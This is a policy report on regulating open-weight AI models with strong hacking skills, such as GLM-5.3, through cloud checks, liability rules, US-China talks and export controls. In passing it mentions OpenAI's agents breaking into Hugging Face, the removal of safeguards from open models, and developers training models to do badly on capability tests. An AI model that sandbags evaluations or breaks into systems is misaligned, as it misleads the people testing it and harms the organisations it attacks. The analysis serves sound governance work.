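The largest open models need expensive hardware, which many users rent from cloud companies that could check their identities. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers and report foreigners who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The department had not adopted the rule when Biden left office, and Trump then rescinded the executive order that the reporting requirement was based on. Cloud companies still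 collect names and payment details for their own reasons, but customers can get past an ordinary billing check with a stolen card or a front company.

A hosting company that only rents out servers usually cannot tell which model a customer runs without inspecting private data, which honest customers would resent. If the company runs the model for its customers, it receives every request and could screen them, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The hosts in Epoch AI's Firefox test did not block any requests.

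Competition discourages such screening. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that Amazon, Microsoft and specialist hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks can all offer the same published model, which pushes its price towards the cost of computing. A host that pays for monitoring and mistakenly refuses some legitimate security work will lose customers to hosts that don't screen. A law requiring every host in a country to screen would remove that disadvantage among them, but not against hosts in countries without such a law.

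According to Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. A customer check might have helped investigators trace those hackers if they used a hosted copy, but it would have made no difference if they ran the model on their own machines.

Existing American sanctions don't close this gap. The Commerce Department has put Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.3, on its trade blacklist, according to Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI*. The listing restricts what American companies may sell to Zhipu, but they may still download its models. Amazon Web Services offers Zhipu's models to its customers.

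Governments have also limited their own use of Chinese AI, as Australia and Texas did in early 2025 when they banned DeepSeek from government devices. Such bans can protect official data from a foreign company, but they don't stop outsiders from using the model to attack the government. If they also cover copies that an agency runs on its own machines, they can deprive its security staff of the kind of model that Hugging Face needed in July. Lingua Sinica describes a proposal by the German professor Jürgen Seitz to run Chinese models on European servers, which would address the data risk without giving up the models.

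### Crime and compensation

Breaking into a computer is a crime in most countries, whether or not the attacker uses AI. Supplying tools for it can also be a crime, but prosecutors usually have to prove that the supplier intended the tools to be used for a crime. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems covers programs designed or adapted primarily for such offences and supplied with the intention that they be used to commit one. British law also covers anyone who supplies a tool believing that it is likely to be used in an offence.

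Z.ai is unlikely to meet the EU test, because it sells GLM-5.3 mainly for programming. Someone who retrains the model on attacks and advertises it to criminals, as the sellers of WormGPT did with earlier models, could easily meet it. The outcome is less clear for people who publish versions without refusals and say they are for research. It would depend largely on messages and advertising that show what they expected buyers to do.

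Victims would have trouble getting compensation from a developer. The EU's new product liability directive covers software, including AI, but only products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, so it does not apply to GLM-5.3. It excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a developer that also sells subscriptions might not qualify. It is meant for individuals who suffer injury, damaged property or lost data, not companies that lose money to extortion. Under older negligence rules, a victim would have to show that the attacker used the developer's model and could not have succeeded without it, which is hard if the model ran on a private machine. Tse and colleagues say it is not yet settled who is responsible when someone alters a published model for harmful purposes.

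### The dispute over prohibition

In July 2026, 25 companies and other organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, responded to possible American restrictions by publishing an open letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Google did not sign at first, as The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans* reported, but it had signed by the time the list passed 70 names.

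The letter's best argument against a ban is that it would drive open development abroad. An American ban would remove American open models while leaving Chinese ones online, so defenders would have fewer models and attackers would lose little. This argument is convincing as long as other countries keep publishing models of similar strength. It is weaker against a rule that only requires testing before publication, because most models could pass the tests and most developers could publish them soon afterwards.

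The signatories also argue that openness lets many people find a model's weaknesses and build safeguards. Amodei doubted that. In his favour, the developer of a closed model can see new attacks and fix the safeguard for everyone, whereas attackers can probe an open model in private for as long as they like, and a repair reaches only those who install it. But work such as the Deep Ignorance experiments is easier for outsiders when they have the weights. Open weights can help researchers study safeguards while also making it harder to keep those safeguards working in use.

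Brockman's warning of 17 August is most convincing about timing, because attackers may gain the ability to build exploits before maintainers have fixed the flaws that vetted defenders reported. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* replied that such alarm might be exaggerated, citing Kimi K3's weak results at building exploits, but GLM-5.3 later did far better in independent tests. A better reply is that investigators have confirmed few attacks that depended on open models, and that the summer's most prominent AI break-in, at Hugging Face, came from OpenAI's own closed models.

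Anthropic wants governments to test sufficiently capable models independently, including GLM-5.3's successors, and developers to put safeguards on models with advanced hacking skills, Kumari reports. These measures stop short of a ban. The case for testing is strong because it takes little time and effort. Japan AISI needed only days to run ExploitBench on GLM-5.3, and Moonshot accepted official testing of Kimi K3 before it published the weights. But testing protects people only if someone acts on the results, and neither the US nor the UK government can make a Chinese developer delay a release. Safeguards would also add little protection if anyone could remove them, as Anthropic found with GLM-5.3. Strict tests would burden Anthropic's open competitors more than Anthropic, which can change a model after release.

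The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, proposes rewarding leading laboratories with protection from antitrust law if they commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The laboratories want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. An American model no better at hacking than GLM-5.3 would add little risk. However, the plan gives Z.ai no reason to hold back a stronger model, and a fixed schedule could pressure evaluators to approve releases.

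An outright American ban on open-weight models would also face a constitutional challenge. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A court might treat weights differently because they are numbers that nobody can read as they would a program, but the question is open.

### One model along the chain

Suppose a developer in China publishes a model like GLM-5.3. Someone in Europe downloads it, removes its refusals, rents machines in a country with no customer checks and uses it to break into a company somewhere else. The rules in force in December 2026 would apply as follows:

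| Step | Rule | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Publication from China | Advance registration | The ministry has a record of the release |
| Offer to people in the EU | AI Act | Copyright policy and data summary; tests and incident reports only if the model poses systemic risk |
| Storage on a repository | The site's own terms | The site can delete its copy |
| Download and alteration | None that normally applies | None |
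| Rented machines abroad | Local law and the host's terms | Depends on the host |
| Break-in | Criminal law | Punishment if the police find the attacker |

The Chinese registration duty did not apply to GLM-5.3 itself, because Z.ai published the weights seven weeks before the duty took effect. California's law would not apply at any step, because the model is too small.

Only a rule that applied before publication could have kept the weights from everyone, and only China could in practice have enforced one. If China had required a licence and taken four months to grant it, the weights would have come out in mid-December. But people could already use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's paid service, so the delay would have prevented attacks only if Z.ai had also screened requests or limited the service to vetted customers.

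Of the rules that apply after a model is published, customer checks are the most likely to have changed the outcome in this example, because the attacker rented machines. The checks would have helped only if they applied in the country where the machines were, and if the host either noticed the attack or kept records good enough for the police. They would not have stopped a state or a gang with its own servers. The AI Act could have forced better testing if the Commission had designated the model before its release, but the attacker would still have had the same files if the developer had reported the results and published anyway.

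## Agreements between states

In 2026 the strongest open-weight models for hacking came from China, and the American and British governments cannot make a Chinese developer delay a release. China would face the same problem if it restrained its own developers while other countries did not. Only an agreement between governments could bind developers in more than one country. The United States and China began talking about AI again in 2026.

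### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The US and Chinese governments had last held official talks on AI in May 2024, according to Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, in *Foreign Policy*. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume them at their meeting in Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was a protocol "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reported that both governments worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. Taken literally, Bessent's aim rules out publishing the weights of a dangerous model, but neither government seems to have said publicly that the talks would restrict publication.

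The United States and China held the first session of their AI dialogue in the United States in September, as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. On 25 September the White House announced a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, and China confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical, though the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where China uses "AI". Both describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", and neither quoted passage mentions open weights or hacking.

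Bessent's public remarks covered more than the announcements. In September he named runaway AI agents as a main topic, Sing Tao Daily reported. He came closest to addressing open weights on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

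Neither government has publicly defined an "incident". A commentary on Huxiu, a Chinese business site, argued that the main unsettled question was who decides whether an event seriously threatens national security, and that China did not want one side to set the threshold alone. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

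Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. That suits closed models, because the developer can keep records of what they do, as OpenAI did when its agents broke into Hugging Face. But if a gang in a third country uses GLM-5.3 on its own server to attack a power company, Z.ai and the Chinese government will probably not know until the victim does. The channel could still be useful after an attack, because Beijing could deny involvement before Washington mistook the use of a Chinese model for a Chinese state attack.

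Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This was the main result on AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included it, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither government had explained how it would work. Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. But Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

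The next formal session was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News. There appears to be no public report that it took place or that the delegations discussed open weights.

In the CNBC interview, Bessent blamed Chinese models for any AI-based attack and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. But most of the known cases involve closed American models. A government that relies on its lead for protection also has less reason to negotiate limits on both sides.

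### China's reasons to publish and to hold back

China's government presents AI as something the whole world should share. Its 2025 action plan on global AI governance encourages cross-border open-source communities, and foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the dialogue with Washington should help AI serve the "common welfare of the international community". Free models fit this message and attract users. According to the Huxiu commentary, American models handled 76% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in September 2025. A year later, Chinese models processed 61.2 trillion tokens a week there, about three times as many as American ones. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and often choose by price, so these figures probably overstate China's share of worldwide use.

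Remler, who writes from the standpoint of American national security, argues that such adoption gives the Chinese Communist Party power over foreign companies that depend on Chinese systems. Open weights give it less power than a hosted service would, because nobody in Beijing can switch off a copy running in Jakarta. Its influence would have to come from supplying the next version or from the tools and standards that develop around the models.

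Publication also helps China's AI industry. Chinese developers have too few advanced chips to serve the whole world, but foreign hosting companies can run published models on their own chips. At home, the government wants businesses and public bodies to adopt AI under its AI Plus programme, and free models make that cheaper.

But China's own networks are also in danger. Chinese banks and hospitals use much of the same open-source software as those elsewhere, so a gang can use GLM-5.3 against them too. These institutions also benefit less from restricted American models, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. Xiao argues that sustained dialogue is a strategic necessity because the risks of the most advanced models cross borders, even though dialogue cannot end the rivalry. Xiao adds that the leaders of DeepSeek and Z.ai have begun to publicly stress safety testing and responsible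 deployment.

China might also want to keep a strong hacking model for its own intelligence services. Withholding the weights for that reason would keep them from criminals, but defenders would get no head start unless the government let them use the model.

The automatic licences for open release in the commerce ministry's October proposal suggest that, at present, the interest in publishing is stronger.

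A limit on open weights would also hurt China more than the United States, because Chinese developers publish their strongest models and leading American developers do not. American companies that sell closed models might even gain customers. Beijing would presumably want something in return, and more advanced chips would be an obvious request. According to Huxiu, however, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, kept chip controls off the agenda. Washington tightened those controls again on 16 November. The United States may find it easier to offer help to Chinese cyber defenders.

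### What an agreement could contain

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Smaller commitments are possible without one. Four of them, from least to most demanding, are:

| Commitment | What the parties must verify | What a party gains by cheating |
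|---|---|---|
| Shared tests | That each side tests the model people will actually get, and tries hard to bring out its abilities | A low score, and so less pressure to delay |
| Notice before release | That the notice is early and describes the right model | The customers that a surprise launch attracts |
| A common head start for defenders | That those who get access report and fix the flaws they find | Secret flaws to use for spying |
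| Thresholds for withholding weights | That scores are honest and nobody publishes or leaks a model above the line | The strongest open model on the market |

**Shared tests** already exist among allies. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together before Moonshot published its weights, but they could run only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. Since 2024 both institutes have belonged to an international network that has run joint testing exercises. Its other members include Japan and the European Union, but not China. Sharing the work could speed up publication. Remler proposed in June that assessments be published within 72 hours of a model's release, complaining that the US Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months late.

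Sharing hacking tests with a rival state is risky because a collection of flawed programs with an automatic grader is also good material for training models to build exploits. The two states could share tests that use old, public flaws, as ExploitBench does, and keep their newer tests private. They would also have to agree on software settings, since unsuitable ones spoiled Japan AISI's first run with GLM-5.3.

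Cheating on an open model's test would be hard to hide for long, because the other country can repeat the test within days once the weights are released. A closed model is harder to check, because outsiders can test only what its developer lets them reach. Shared tests would therefore make China's open models easier to inspect than America's closed ones, and the Chinese government might object.

**Notice before release** would take little effort. China's commerce ministry could pass on details from the export registrations it already receives. The US government would need a similar arrangement with American developers. The notice could include a hash of the weights, so the other government could check that the published files were the ones announced. If the developer changed the model after a late safety test, it would have to send a new hash.

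Advance notice gives testers time to prepare and maintainers a reason to fix the most dangerous flaws in their software first, but it does not prevent attacks by itself.

**A common head start** would help defenders most but would also be the easiest commitment to abuse. If Anthropic let a Chinese bank's security team use its strongest Mythos model, the team might pass the flaws it found to an intelligence service or save the model's answers for a Chinese developer to train on. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to its industry ministry within two days. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use. So each side has grounds to suspect the other's defenders. A government that had a strong model but reported few flaws would look suspicious, but it would be hard to prove that it was hiding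 some.

The developers could avoid much of this problem by sharing the flaws a model finds but not the model itself. They would scan widely used open-source software and report the flaws to its maintainers, whose fixes would then be available in every country. Anthropic and Z.ai already do some of this without an agreement. This approach would not protect software whose code only Chinese companies can see, so those companies would have to scan it with Chinese models.

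**Thresholds for withholding weights** would need a shared definition of danger, and unofficial talks have begun to work on one. More than 30 American and Chinese participants met in Dubai in November 2025 to discuss a framework for tiers of AI risk, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). They worked through specific scenarios and compared what each side meant by "loss of control". For hacking, a threshold could be based on how many previously unseen vulnerabilities a model can exploit without help.

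It would be easy to notice if a company published a model above the agreed capability limit. It would be harder to notice that a developer had trained its model to do badly on the test, or to prove who was behind an anonymous leak. A government harmed by the release could retaliate, but it could not get the weights back.

An agreement between two countries would also leave out everyone else. A company in a third country could take a published model below the threshold and train it past that point, much as Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3. A limit of a few months would be easier to keep than a permanent one, because outsiders would have less time to overtake a developer that obeyed it.

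### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

States have jointly restricted trade in hacking tools before. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is a group of 42 countries that agree on lists of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. Each member controls exports of the listed items under its own law. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, the members added controls related to "intrusion software".

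The members defined intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and either to extract or change data, or to make a program run instructions from outside. Many exploits fit this definition. The members restricted the systems that create, operate or deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. The restricted technology can include technical explanations.

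Security researchers objected because the wording also covered their own work. A researcher often has to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, and explaining that exploit to a maintainer abroad could count as exporting technology. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring a licence for such exports to every country except Canada. Google warned that it might need thousands of licences. That autumn, uncertainty about the rules led HP to pull out of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers demonstrate flaws so that manufacturers can fix them.

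The department dropped its draft after hundreds of mostly critical comments, and the United States asked the other members to change the text. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. They also narrowed the rule on software that operates intrusion tools so that it covers only the tools' "command and control". An AI agreement should include such an exemption from the start. Without one, China's proposal to license exports of AI-assisted vulnerability discovery could discourage Chinese researchers from reporting flaws to foreign maintainers.

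Wassenaar export controls are poorly suited to open weights. An official can refuse a spyware company's sale to a particular customer, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 without permission. The Wassenaar lists also exempt software that is available to everyone without limits on redistribution, which would probably include published weights. And a general coding model is not "specially designed" for break-ins, even if it is good at them.

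Wassenaar also lacks the membership and the powers that an AI agreement would need. China is not a member, and Russia, which is, can block changes because members decide by consensus. The arrangement has no inspectors, and each government decides which exports to allow. Italy, for example, gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015 and withdrew it a year later.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement took four years to correct its 2013 text on intrusion software, and the United States did not issue its own rule until October 2021. Open-weight models catch up with closed ones within months, so an agreement negotiated and implemented that slowly would be out of date long before it took effect.
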